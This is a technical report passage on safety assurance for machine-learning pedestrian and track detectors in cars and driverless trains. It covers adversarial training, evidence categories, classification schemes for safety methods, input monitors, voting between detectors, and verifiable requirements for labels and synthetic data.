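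$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss on an image $x_i$ with the label $y_i$. The alteration $\delta_i$ may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner part of the formula, the maximum, is the attack, and the outer part, the minimum, is the training. A common procedure alternates between them:

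1. Developers take a few training images and choose a limit, such as 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
2. They keep the weights fixed and calculate, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. They shift every pixel slightly in the harmful direction and undo any change beyond the limit. They usually repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. They keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
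5. They discard the altered images and continue with the next few.

A much simpler detector shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score $s$, and converts the score to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose an image of a pedestrian has a score of 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02, which is about 5 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5. The probability falls to 0.38, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 misses the pedestrian. The loss rises from 0.20 to 0.97, and training on the altered image pushes the weights towards values that are harder to exploit.

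Houben and colleagues still consider adversarial training one of the most effective defences, but a slow one. With ten rounds of attack for each adjustment of the weights, it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. In a deep network, the search finds a harmful alteration but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training cannot replace formal verification. The search also excludes printed patches, which change a few pixels by more than the limit $\varepsilon$ allows.

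### Data or training objective?

Houben and colleagues describe adversarial training as a form of data augmentation in which the altered images are meant to make the network's decisions more robust and need not resemble anything the car will meet. They also describe it as a defence, grouping it with methods that modify the network or its training.

The right description depends on what the developers do. If they attack a finished network once, save the altered images and add them to the training set, they change the data, and a reviewer can open and count the added files. In the procedure above, however, the alterations depend on the network's current weights, and the developers discard the altered images after each step. The stored dataset stays the same, but the training objective changes.

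For the simple detector, developers can even get the same result without producing any altered images. The worst alteration always moves the score in the wrong direction by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as long as no pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1. They can put this directly into the loss:

$$\ell = \log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(-y\,s+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_j |w_j|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

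In this formula, $y$ is 1 for an image with a pedestrian and −1 for one without, and $w_j$ are the weights. When $\varepsilon = 0$, it is the ordinary loss. No such simple formula exists for a deep network, so developers have to generate the images, but they are still minimising a different function from the ordinary loss.

Adversarial training in this form therefore belongs with changes to the training objective. A reviewer can't tell from a description of the dataset that the developers used the method, so the developers also need to record the type of attack, the limit $\varepsilon$ and the number of rounds. If they later replace the network, they have to run the whole procedure again.

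### Sorting evidence by its role in the argument

The survey helps a team find methods, but a safety case also has to explain what each result contributes. Simon Burton, of the project partner Fraunhofer IKS, sorts evidence on this basis. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts with a safety contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The output of the learned system $M$ must satisfy the guarantees $G$ for every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$. For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be daylight and an upright person within 50 metres, and the guarantee might be that the system reports the person's position to within 50 centimetres. $M$ includes any processing after the network, such as a plausibility check.

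Nobody can prove this for every possible image. Engineers instead set a minimum success rate, the acceptance criterion $AC$, and estimate the failure rate $\lambda$ from tests:

$$\lambda = \frac{\#\{i : A(i) \land \neg G(i, M(i))\}}{\#\{i : A(i)\}}, \qquad 1-\lambda > AC$$

Burton then distinguishes four categories of evidence. The examples here apply them to pedestrian detection.

| Category | Example |
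|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | The share of pedestrians the system misses in a representative test |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | The increase in missed pedestrians when engineers add noise to the images |
| Effectiveness of design-time measures | A comparison of detectors with and without adversarial training |
| Effectiveness of operation-time measures | The share of the detector's errors that a plausibility check catches |

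Engineers collect the other categories partly because the first, though it seems to answer the question directly, can require too many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and successive video frames don't count as independent.

The formula for $\lambda$ also gives every test image equal weight, so it is accurate only if the mix of images matches what the car will meet. Suppose a contract also covers darkness and allows a failure rate of up to 4%. The test has 800 pedestrians by day, of whom the detector misses 8, and 200 at night, of whom it misses 20. The measured failure rate is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%, so the detector passes. If half the pedestrians the car meets appear at night, the true rate is 5.5%, and the detector should have failed. Burton points out that nobody can know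 the real distribution of inputs exactly, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

Evidence from the second category makes such errors easier to spot. If engineers know that the detector is weak in poor light, they can check whether the test contains enough night scenes. Design-time measures should prevent insufficiencies from arising in the network, and operation-time measures should stop the remaining errors from leading to an unsafe action.

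Houben and colleagues' survey puts adversarial training and testing with adversarial images in the same family, whereas Burton's scheme classes the training as a design-time measure and the test as an evaluation of an insufficiency. The distinction is useful because a team can carry out adversarial training perfectly and still have a brittle network. The team needs a test, not just a record of the training, to find out whether it helped.

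The categories also depend on one another. Engineers may accept a higher error rate from the network if a later check reliably removes those errors. If another team then loosens the check to avoid unnecessary braking, the network's error limit may no longer be strict enough, even though the network hasn't changed.

Burton expects engineers to go through the cycle of measuring and improving several times. He thinks that for many applications they won't reach a convincing argument unless they also expect less of the system, for example by restricting the situations in which it operates.

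### Effects on pedestrian detection

Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation from the University of Oldenburg, demonstrates brittleness with an image from the CityPersons dataset. When "salt and pepper" noise turns scattered pixels white or black, a modern detector misses the pedestrian directly in front of the car. This example shows that the weakness exists, but a single image can't show how common it is.

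The project's book includes work on reducing the same weakness. In a chapter by Klingner and Fingscheidt, a network that assigns each pixel to a type of object became more robust against noise and attacks when it also learned to estimate depth, which needed no additional labels. Another chapter combines two kinds of compression in a way that makes the network more robust, so the side effect described in the survey is avoidable. Both results concern the robustness of perception networks in general, so a team citing them for a pedestrian detector would have to measure how many more people its detector finds.

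Feifel tries to make the detector itself easier to check. His network represents body parts, such as heads and legs, as separate directions in one of its inner layers. During training, an extra loss term pulls examples of the same body part together and pushes different parts apart. When the detector reports a pedestrian, engineers can check which body parts it found and how closely they match the learned directions. With an ordinary detector, they would need a separate method after training to get a similar explanation, and they couldn't be sure it was accurate.

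The same structure helps with the mismatch between computer-generated and real images. Feifel trains the network on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapts successfully to real scenes, which could greatly reduce labelling. The method is hard to place in the survey because it changes the architecture and the loss function, makes the network easier to interpret and deals with a problem in the data. In Burton's scheme it is simply a design-time measure. To support the method, Feifel proposes detection metrics, which count safety-critical errors, and assurance metrics, which measure the effect of interpretability on safety.

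An explanation in terms of body parts is only indirect evidence of safety. A detector could correctly identify the head and legs of every person it finds but still miss someone whose legs are behind a parked car. The safety case therefore also needs the detection metrics.

KI Absicherung set out to make the safety of machine-learning components provable. In his dissertation, defended in December 2025, Feifel still names the lack of methods and metrics for verifiable evidence as the problem he wants to solve. The German government is also funding another attempt, the project Safe AI Engineering. It has a budget of €34.5 million over three years and aims to set a new standard for safeguarding AI-based vehicle functions, according to *Trustworthy autonomy* from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Its test case is again pedestrian detection, this time in three stages of increasing complexity,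 according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*.

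## Sorting by concern, target of change and stage together

Schwalbe sorted methods by the safety concern they address, what they change, and when in the life cycle engineers apply them. The earlier KI Absicherung survey had grouped them into mixed families instead.

Schwalbe presented the scheme in a talk in May 2023, not in a peer-reviewed paper. The slides list categories for each question and about thirty example methods, but no method is classified on all three questions. The slides also include no test of whether two engineers would classify a method the same way. The categories come from three earlier publications.

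### The origin of each question

Schwalbe takes nine safety concerns from Willers and colleagues and adds three: an inadequate description of the ODD, insufficient plausibility and a lack of efficiency. An output is implausible if it contradicts common knowledge, for example by placing a pedestrian in mid-air. Efficiency covers memory, power consumption and the number of images the network can process each second.

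Schwalbe's dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), criticises the nine concerns as a collection of experience with no argument that it is complete. The talk has no such argument for the twelve either. The dissertation proposes a different list, based on how test images have to change before a detector starts to fail:

- If the detector fails more often when the share of night scenes rises, it has a simple performance problem.
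- If it fails on scenes that fit a logical rule, such as every scene in which only a person's head is visible, its internal logic is faulty.
- If it fails after changes that leave the scene's meaning intact, such as slight noise, it lacks robustness.

This list shows testers what kind of images they need. However, it sorts failures rather than their causes, so it leaves out poor labels and overlapping test data. To know what to fix, a team still needs the classification by safety concern.

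The targets of change come from *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020). The paper, from the KI Absicherung project, sorts the kinds of evidence that a safety case for a DNN needs. Raafatnia helped write both this paper and Bosch's two lists, so the first two parts of the scheme aren't fully independent.

For the stages, Schwalbe cites Rudolph, Voget and Mottok (2018), *A consistent safety case argumentation for artificial intelligence*. They argue that the car industry's safety standards ruled out AI in safety-critical functions. They therefore model an AI system and apply safety arguments from other industries to the model. They consider only networks that are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and that learn outside the car. Schwalbe's stages also assume that learning ends before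 the car drives, so they don't suit a network that keeps learning on the road.

### What a method can change

The second question has the most detailed categories. This table lists them with examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Network design | Specify the image resolution that the network must accept |
| Creation | Data collection | Define which people labellers should mark as pedestrians |
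| Creation | Training | Set a limit for the calibration error |
| Verification | Testing | Measure the miss rate in rain |
| Verification | Formal and semi-formal methods | Prove that small pixel changes can't hide a person |
| Verification | Inspection through a proxy | Read if-then rules that approximate the network |
| Validation | Traditional validation testing | Drive a test car for thousands of kilometres |
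| System level | Input | Remove noise from the image |
| System level | Internal state | Reject a detection if the network is too uncertain |
| System level | Output | Question a pedestrian who vanishes in clear sight |

During creation, engineers write specifications for what the result must be like and guidelines for how people should work. Both matter for the network's design because every design contains assumptions. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same patterns in every part of the image, so it treats a person on the left much like a person on the right without having to learn this from the data.

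For data collection, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues recommend specifying, for example, which unusual cases the images must include, where the images should come from and how accurate the labels must be. For training, they recommend a target failure rate, guidelines for tuning the settings and a system for storing intermediate versions of the network. Storing these versions lets developers return to the best earlier one if the detector gets worse after a change.

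In an inspection through a proxy, engineers examine a heat map or a simpler model that imitates the network. Schwalbe and Schels's V-model survey, published earlier the same year, had placed these methods under validation. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues write that verification and validation are hard to separate in practice, so the choice between the two labels matters little.

For validation, they describe the car industry's usual practice of testing the function on a large amount of randomly collected data from real roads. They expect this to become less effective as functions and their environments become more complex, partly because nobody knows how far a test result applies. If the detector finds a woman beside a red car, engineers would normally assume that it also finds her beside a blue one, but a brittle network may not.

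They therefore want test images to cover three things. The first is experience, such as accident reports and images on which earlier versions failed. The second is the features that people consider important, such as weather and how much of a person is hidden. The third is the features that the network has learned, which engineers can explore through patterns of activity in its units. These learned features are the hardest to cover, partly because nobody knows which possible patterns a real image could produce.

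System-level mechanisms reduce how much the car depends on the network. Engineers can filter the image, monitor the network's uncertainty or check its output against other information. They also have to choose a reaction, such as discarding the output, switching to another detector or slowing the car gently until the situation is clear.

Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues leave compression out of these categories because it isn't meant to make the network more reliable. But they warn that developers must show that the safety argument still holds for the compressed network.

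### Nine methods with three answers

The methods in this table come from Schwalbe's slides, and their classifications follow from the category definitions. The last column uses the stage labels from the talk's diagram.

| Method | Which concern? | What is changed? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding artificial fog to training images | Unrepresentative data, brittleness | Creation: data collection | Learning content |
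| Concept bottleneck (a layer whose units represent named things, such as "leg") | Incomprehensibility | Creation: network design | Model prior |
| Penalty for outputs that flicker between video frames | Brittleness | Creation: training | Learning goal |
| Pruning (removing unimportant weights) | Lack of efficiency | No category | Post-processing |
| Fuzz testing (altering images at random to provoke errors) | Brittleness | Verification: testing | Verification and validation |
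| If-then rules that approximate the network | Incomprehensibility | Verification: inspection | Verification and validation |
| Endurance run | Rare critical situations | Validation | Verification and validation |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Unrepresentative data, shift over time | System level: input | Monitoring |
| Voting between detectors | Brittleness | System level: output | Monitoring |

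The first column of answers makes the table useful for comparing methods. Fog in the training images, the penalty for flicker, fuzz testing and voting all deal with brittleness, but none can replace the others. Fog and the penalty may make the network less brittle. Fuzz testing can show whether they did, and voting limits the damage if the network is still brittle. A team that used four kinds of fuzz testing and nothing else would learn a lot about the detector's brittleness without reducing it.

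Even the people who designed the categories find some methods hard to place. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues list active learning under the training specification, while in the talk Schwalbe lists it under training data. Both placements are reasonable, because the method adds images to the dataset but chooses them during training.

A method's place in the table also doesn't show whether its evidence is reliable. Schwalbe therefore sets separate conditions for using a method's results in a safety case. The method must measure what the claim is about, it must be known to work, and engineers must have applied it correctly. Claims about performance also need suitable metrics and enough representative test data for a statistically significant result.

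### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs consists of a score, a threshold and a reaction. SMIRK's anomaly check calculates its score with a second network that reconstructs the image. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues describe a method called ODIN, which uses the original network's own outputs. A classification network first calculates a raw score $f_i$ for each class and then converts these scores to probabilities. ODIN divides the raw scores by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the conversion. The highest resulting probability is the monitor's score:

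$$S(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Suppose a network distinguishes between pedestrians, cyclists and background. The numbers in this example, and in the others about monitors and voting, are invented.

| Image | Raw scores | $S$ at $T=1$ | $S$ at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: a person pushing a bicycle | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.506 |
| Unfamiliar: a person in a carnival costume | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.477 |

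At a temperature of 1, which gives the network's ordinary confidence, the unfamiliar image has the higher score, so a monitor that raises an alarm at low scores would flag the wrong image first. The score at this temperature depends almost entirely on the lead over the second-best class, which is 5 for the familiar image and 6 for the unfamiliar one. At a temperature of 10, the lead over the third class matters too, and the familiar image scores higher. A threshold of 0.49 would then flag only the unfamiliar image. ODIN also makes small changes to the image and examines how the network responds, which can help to separate familiar from unfamiliar images further.

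With real images the scores overlap, so every threshold leads to some mistakes. Suppose a car processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

| Threshold | Missed alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 40 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 38% |
| 0.49 | 10 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |

The higher threshold catches 30 more unfamiliar images but causes 396 more false alarms. At ten images a second, the drive takes about 17 minutes, so the car would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. It couldn't brake hard each time, but it might be able to rely more on its radar for a moment. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold and the reaction together.

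A monitor that recognises unfamiliar images can also miss most of the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of the 100 unfamiliar images and in 99 of the 9,900 familiar ones. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones would catch 30 of the 129 mistakes, or 23%. The other 99 have causes other than unfamiliarity, which is the only concern the monitor addresses.

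A monitor's target of change depends on how the monitor works. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues list the detection of unfamiliar samples under input, but ODIN under output. The unfamiliarity is in the image, but ODIN calculates its score from the network's response to the image. SMIRK's check fits under input on either reading because it needs only the image. Engineers can use this difference when they choose a monitor. Retraining the detector changes ODIN's scores, so they have to set the threshold again, but it doesn't affect the scores of a separate reconstruction network.

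### Redundancy and voting

In a redundant system, several components do the same job, and a voting rule combines their outputs. According to Schwalbe's dissertation, the components can differ in their training data, model type or sensors.

The voting rule determines which mistakes become rarer. Suppose three detectors make independent mistakes, each missing 1% of pedestrians and reporting a pedestrian in 2% of empty scenes.

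| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detector reports a pedestrian | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| At least two do | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| All three do | 3.0% | 0.0008% |

With three pedestrian detectors, a majority vote reduces both missed pedestrians and false alarms compared with a single detector. Braking when any one detector reports a pedestrian almost eliminates misses but nearly triples the false alarms. Requiring all three to agree has the opposite effect. A safety case therefore needs to specify how many detectors must agree, because two systems with the same three detectors can behave very differently.

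The figures are also too good, because real detectors make some of the same mistakes. A radar is at least unaffected by gaps in the camera images used for training, although it has its own weaknesses.

Voting requires more changes than its place in the table suggests, because the team has to train two more networks or install another sensor before the voting rule can process outputs while the car is driving.

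### Checking that a head belongs to a person

Some safety requirements are ordinary facts about the world. If there is a head at some point in the image, for example, there is usually a person there too. Schwalbe writes this as a logical rule for each position $p$:

$$\mathrm{isHead}(p) \rightarrow \mathrm{isPerson}(p)$$

The rule matters for detecting people behind parked cars. According to the dissertation, a network that doesn't associate heads with people will miss anyone whose body is hidden, even if the head is clearly visible.

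A pedestrian detector usually has no output for heads, so engineers can't check the rule directly. They can add such an output after training:

1. They write down the rule.
2. They use concept analysis: with a few labelled images, they train a small linear model to mark heads from the output of one inner layer. The detector's own weights stay the same.
3. They run the detector and the small model on new images and compare their outputs at each position.

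The outputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and not simply "true" or "false", so Schwalbe uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. One common definition for a rule of this kind, with $h$ for the head value and $q$ for the person value, is:

$$\text{truth} = \min(1,\ 1-h+q)$$

| Scene (invented values) | Head | Person | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detected pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
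| A head above a parked car, person missed | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| An empty road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| A missed pedestrian with the head behind an umbrella | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

An alarm that goes off below 0.5 would catch the person behind the parked car but not the person with the umbrella, because the rule doesn't cover people without visible heads. It could also go off falsely when the detector correctly ignores a face on an advertising poster.

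A more fundamental limit is that the small model gets all its information from the detector. If the chosen layer contains no trace of the head, both values are low and the rule counts as satisfied. The check can therefore find cases where the network has the right information and fails to use it, but not cases where the information is missing. A separate head detector with its own camera would be more independent but would cost more.

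The check also depends on how well the small model finds heads. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, tried the technique on a simpler problem. They trained a network that classified small images of 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy, then added a second model to locate the digit "3" on speed limit signs. The second model had to use a fairly large patch of the layer's output, because the lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same.

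Schwalbe and Schels measured the overlap between the marked area and the true area, where 1 is a perfect match. Their best training method reached an average of 0.47, and several others stayed below 0.1. So the small model located the digit only roughly, even though all the signs looked very similar.

In the dissertation, Schwalbe improves the technique and applies it to full-size object detectors and body parts. Schwalbe gets enough labels by generating them automatically from datasets that already mark points on the human body. A monitor with a single simple rule found a considerable number of detection errors, but Schwalbe writes that it still needs trials with more rules and a direct comparison of more networks.

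The same rule can serve several purposes, which the three questions help distinguish. The concern is insufficient plausibility in every case.

| Use of the rule | What is changed? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Find images that break the rule and add similar ones to the training data | Creation: data collection | Learning content |
| Retrain the network with a penalty for breaking the rule | Creation: training | Learning goal |
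| Measure how often the network breaks the rule on test images | Verification: testing | Verification and validation |
| Raise an alarm when the network breaks the rule on the road | System level: internal state and output | Monitoring |

The second use was still an untested proposal in the dissertation. Because one rule appears in four different rows, engineers should classify each use of a method rather than its name.

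### Where the questions overlap

The categories for "what is changed?" include verification and validation, but neither changes the detector. If engineers run it on 1,000 new images, its weights stay the same. They may add training images because of the results, but that is a separate step.

The publications behind the scheme help to explain the mismatch. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues designed their categories to sort evidence. Schwalbe's dissertation explains that the categories group methods by what they should achieve: improving the model, verifying or validating its properties, or reducing the risk through the surrounding system. Verification fits well in that grouping, but the talk lists almost the same categories under the heading "What is changed?", where verification doesn't fit.

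The stages have a similar problem. Schwalbe's diagram for "when is it applied?" has labels for the learning content, the prior model, the learning goal, the training procedure and the finished network. Some of these labels suggest a time, but the learning content (the training data) and the network are things. For artificial fog, the target of change is "data collection" and the stage is "learning content". Both mean that engineers changed the training data.

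In the dissertation, Schwalbe uses nearly the same list of ingredients to subdivide the measures taken during development. The list therefore helped to classify methods by target of change in 2022 and by life-cycle stage in 2023. The two classifications overlap most at the top level. The talk ends by grouping all the methods into creation, verification and validation, and system design, and these groups fit either classification. In the table of nine methods, a method's target group predicts its stage group in every case except pruning.

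Classifying methods separately by life-cycle stage would be useful if the same target could be changed at different stages. For example, a team may correct labels in its data before training. Two years after the car goes on sale, it may add images of a new kind of scooter that cars have sent back. Both change the data, but only the second requires an organisation that still exists and is paying attention after the sale. The talk's scheme classifies both as "learning content".

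### A small repair

The smallest change that removes both problems is to require every target of change to be a thing and every stage to be a period of time. The concerns can stay as they are. The targets are then the specification, the data, the architecture and training, and detection in the surrounding system, plus "nothing" for methods that only produce evidence. The stages are creation, checks before release, and operation.

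| Method | Target of change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Adding artificial fog to training images | Data | Creation |
| Concept bottleneck | Architecture and training | Creation |
| Pruning | Architecture and training | Creation |
| Counting wrong labels before training | Nothing | Creation |
| Fuzz testing | Nothing | Checks before release |
| Endurance run | Nothing | Checks before release |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Detection in the surrounding system | Operation |
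| Adding images from cars on the road | Data | Operation |

Pruning now has a target, and target and stage no longer determine each other, since "data" and "nothing" each occur with two stages. The target also makes it easy to find concerns that a team is measuring but not addressing, because every method for them has "nothing" as its target.

The repaired scheme groups tests, proofs, inspections and endurance runs under "nothing", although they provide very different guarantees. The original categories separate these methods and match the types of evidence that safety auditors already know. A team that uses the repaired scheme for a safety case would have to record the type of evidence as a fourth answer.

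The repaired stages also don't show the order of steps within creation. Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, normally comes after training, and a test of the original network doesn't necessarily apply to the pruned one. If the table lists the stage only as "creation", a reviewer can't tell whether the developers tested the network before or after pruning it.

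## A table of concerns, stages and requirements for a driverless train

A safety case built on a list of concerns is open to two objections. Nobody can show that the list is complete, so the system may still fail for a reason that no one wrote down. The list also doesn't specify which measures each concern needs or how good the results must be. For example, if a team reports that its test images activated 80% of a network's units, it has no experience or experiment by which to judge whether 80% is enough for a safe train. Schwalbe's three questions don't settle this, because they sort methods by purpose and not by how well they have to work.

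In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer by adding a requirement for every concern to the usual table of concerns and methods. They call these verifiable requirements and word each one so that the evidence shows whether or not it is met.

The example is a driverless regional train from the German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025 according to Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß). Driverless metros already run on protected tracks, but a regional train runs through open country and has to detect people, fallen trees and cars on the line. The project assumed that only machine learning could do this.

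### The hazard list behind the table

Most of the concerns come from an earlier list in *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), which drew on Bosch's 2020 list. The paper describes 24 safety concerns, which Schnitzer and colleagues then called "AI hazards", and labels each by life-cycle stage, level and mode. The level shows whether the AI developers alone should act or a wider group that includes experts on the application.

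The mode shows what kind of evidence a team can expect. Overfitting, in which a network fits its training data too closely, is a technical hazard, and engineers can measure it by comparing results on training data and new data. Discrimination is socio-technical, because people have to decide what counts as fair before anyone can measure it. A poor choice of network is procedural. Nobody can measure it, so the developer writes down the reasons for the choice and a second person checks them. Ten of the 24 hazards are procedural, so a team that relied only on measurements would have no evidence for them.

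At every stage, the team selects the relevant hazards, decides how to assess them and sets acceptance criteria. If a hazard fails its criterion, the team applies a remedy and repeats all the measurements, because fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, training a network to cope with noise can make it less accurate on clean data.

Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues tried this on a network that detects a type of power-grid ground fault that can start wildfires. They ruled out discrimination because the data contain only currents and voltages, but kept drift because the climate differs between grids. They only simulated the framework's use, in four hours of interviews with the lead data scientist and a domain expert about four of the hazards. They conclude that the case shows the framework is effective, but the interviews show only that experts can follow the process, not that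 it makes a power grid safer.

The safe.trAIn project adapted the list to include 22 concerns. It left out excessive automation, privacy threats and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. It added concerns about integrating the network into the rest of the system.

### Four elements and four steps

The method has four elements: the concerns, the measures that assess or reduce them, the life-cycle stages, and the verifiable requirements. A team combines them in four steps:

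1. Experts on AI, safety and railways select the concerns that apply. If the developers use no computer-generated images, for instance, the experts drop the concern about synthetic data.
2. They break each concern down into goals specific enough to measure. For a train, "lack of robustness" includes fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory.
3. They write one or more verifiable requirements for each goal.
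4. They apply the measures at the appropriate stages. If a result doesn't meet its requirement, they improve the component and measure again.

A requirement can be verifiable without containing a measurement. To address poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring that developers justify their choices and that at least $n$ independent experts approve the reasons. The more critical the application, the higher $n$ should be.

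The team records the results in a table with columns for the concern, life-cycle stage, verifiable requirement, measure and system component. A concern that affects two components or two stages gets a row for each. The table becomes long in a system with many learned components, but a data engineer can filter it for the data stage to get a list of tasks.

Schnitzer and colleagues fill in ten rows for one component, the track detector. They leave out the component column, since it would be the same in every row, and add a column for the goals. This version shortens their wording.

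| Concern | Stage | Goal | Verifiable requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Data | Sound labelling process | Labelling follows quality guidelines | Labelling guidelines |
| Inaccurate labels | Data | Sound labelling process | Labellers know the guidelines | Knowledge test |
| Inaccurate labels | Data | Checked labels with known effects | An inspector reviews more than $x$% of labels | Manual inspection of a sample |
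| Inaccurate labels | Data | Checked labels with known effects | Label errors change the score by at most a set amount | Label sensitivity test |
| Inaccurate labels | Data | Automatic detection of errors | Developers correct or remove every image the check flags | Confident learning |
| Synthetic data | Data | Similar performance on real images | The two scores differ by at most a set amount | Performance comparison |
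| Synthetic data | Data | Similar processing of real images | Activations differ by at most a set amount | Neuron activation comparison |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Attacks are irrelevant | Experts approve the argument | Written argument |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | Robustness to natural disturbances | The score is high enough in every listed condition | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | No unknown weaknesses | The score is high enough on newly found difficult images | Counterfactual analysis |

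Unlike Schwalbe's scheme, the table has no column for the target of change. All five rows on synthetic data and robustness contain a test or an argument rather than a change to the network. A team changes the network only if a test fails, and it would then have to add rows to record what it did.

### Intersection over union

The track detector decides for every pixel of a camera image whether it belongs to the track. Schnitzer and colleagues score the result with intersection over union (IoU), the same measure of overlap that SMIRK's developers used for boxes around pedestrians:

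$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap L|}{|P \cup L|}$$

$P$ is the set of pixels that the detector marks as track, and $L$ is the set that the label marks. Suppose the label marks 12 pixels in a 100-pixel image. The detector also marks 12, and nine of them match the label. Together the two sets cover 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 pixels, so the IoU is 9/15, or 0.6.

Counting correct pixels would give a much higher score. The detector is wrong about only six pixels, three it missed and three it marked by mistake, so it is right about 94% of the pixels. A detector that marked nothing would still be right about 88% of them, because most of the image isn't track, but its IoU would be zero.

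On railways, a detector can miss distant track and still have a high IoU, because that track takes up very few pixels. This matters because a train needs a long distance to stop. If a label covers 1,000 pixels and only 30 of them show track beyond 200 metres, a detector that misses those 30 and gets everything else right has an IoU of 0.97. A team that uses average IoU in its requirements should therefore check distant track separately.

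### Inaccurate labels

One labeller may mark only the steel rails as "track", while another may include the sleepers and the gravel between them. The labelling guidelines therefore have to define the term. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend separate roles for labellers and reviewers, and they worry more about systematic errors than random ones, because experiments have shown that networks can learn well despite many random errors.

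The manual inspection requirement is easy to verify but weak. A report that an inspector has reviewed more than $x$% of the labels is enough to meet it. If the inspector found that a third of those labels were wrong and corrected them, the detector would still meet the requirement, although about a third of the remaining labels would probably be wrong too. A limit on the error rate in the sample would be more useful.

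The label sensitivity test measures how much labelling errors matter:

1. Developers take a set of images with accurate labels and make a copy.
2. They introduce a particular kind of error into the copy, for example by shifting the edge of the track by a few pixels.
3. They train one network on each set, with the same architecture and settings.
4. They test both networks on separate images with accurate labels and compare the scores.

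If $s_{\text{acc}}$ and $s_{\text{inacc}}$ are the two average IoU scores, the requirement is

$$|s_{\text{acc}} - s_{\text{inacc}}| \le \varepsilon$$

Scores of 0.90 and 0.88 differ by 0.02, so the detector would pass with a limit of 0.03. The test can also show which errors do the most damage, so that inspectors know what to look for. But developers can test only the errors they have thought of. The result applies to the real detector only if they train it in the same way as the two networks in the experiment. Training runs can also differ slightly by chance, so developers need to repeat the comparison to know whether a difference of 0.02 is meaningful.

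Confident learning is a method for finding errors in existing labels. Developers train a separate model and use it to estimate the probability of "track" for pixels it wasn't trained on. They then calculate the model's average confidence for each class. If the average is 0.9 for pixels labelled "track", a pixel labelled "not track" is suspicious when the model gives it a 0.97 probability of being track. Developers count these conflicts to estimate how often labellers confuse the classes. Schnitzer and colleagues turn the result into a score for each image, and developers correct or remove images that score too low.

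The method depends on how good the separate model is. It also works poorly for errors that all the labellers make. If none of them marked track inside tunnels, the model would learn to ignore it too, and its output would match the labels. The written guidelines and independent reviewers protect better against these systematic errors, which are the more dangerous kind.

### Real and synthetic images

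Developers can't collect many real images of people in front of moving trains, so they generate some by computer. They must show that the detector treats these images like real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues consider it insufficient to compare the average IoU on real and synthetic images, because the result depends heavily on which images the developers choose. For example, a detector could score 0.85 on both sets even though the synthetic images look unrealistic, because they show easy scenes.

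Developers therefore also compare what happens inside the network. They choose a layer, run both sets of images through the network and record which of the layer's units respond. This example uses invented figures and has only two units, each either active or inactive.

| Active units | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 30% |
| Only the first | 30% | 30% |
| Only the second | 10% | 10% |
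| Neither | 10% | 30% |

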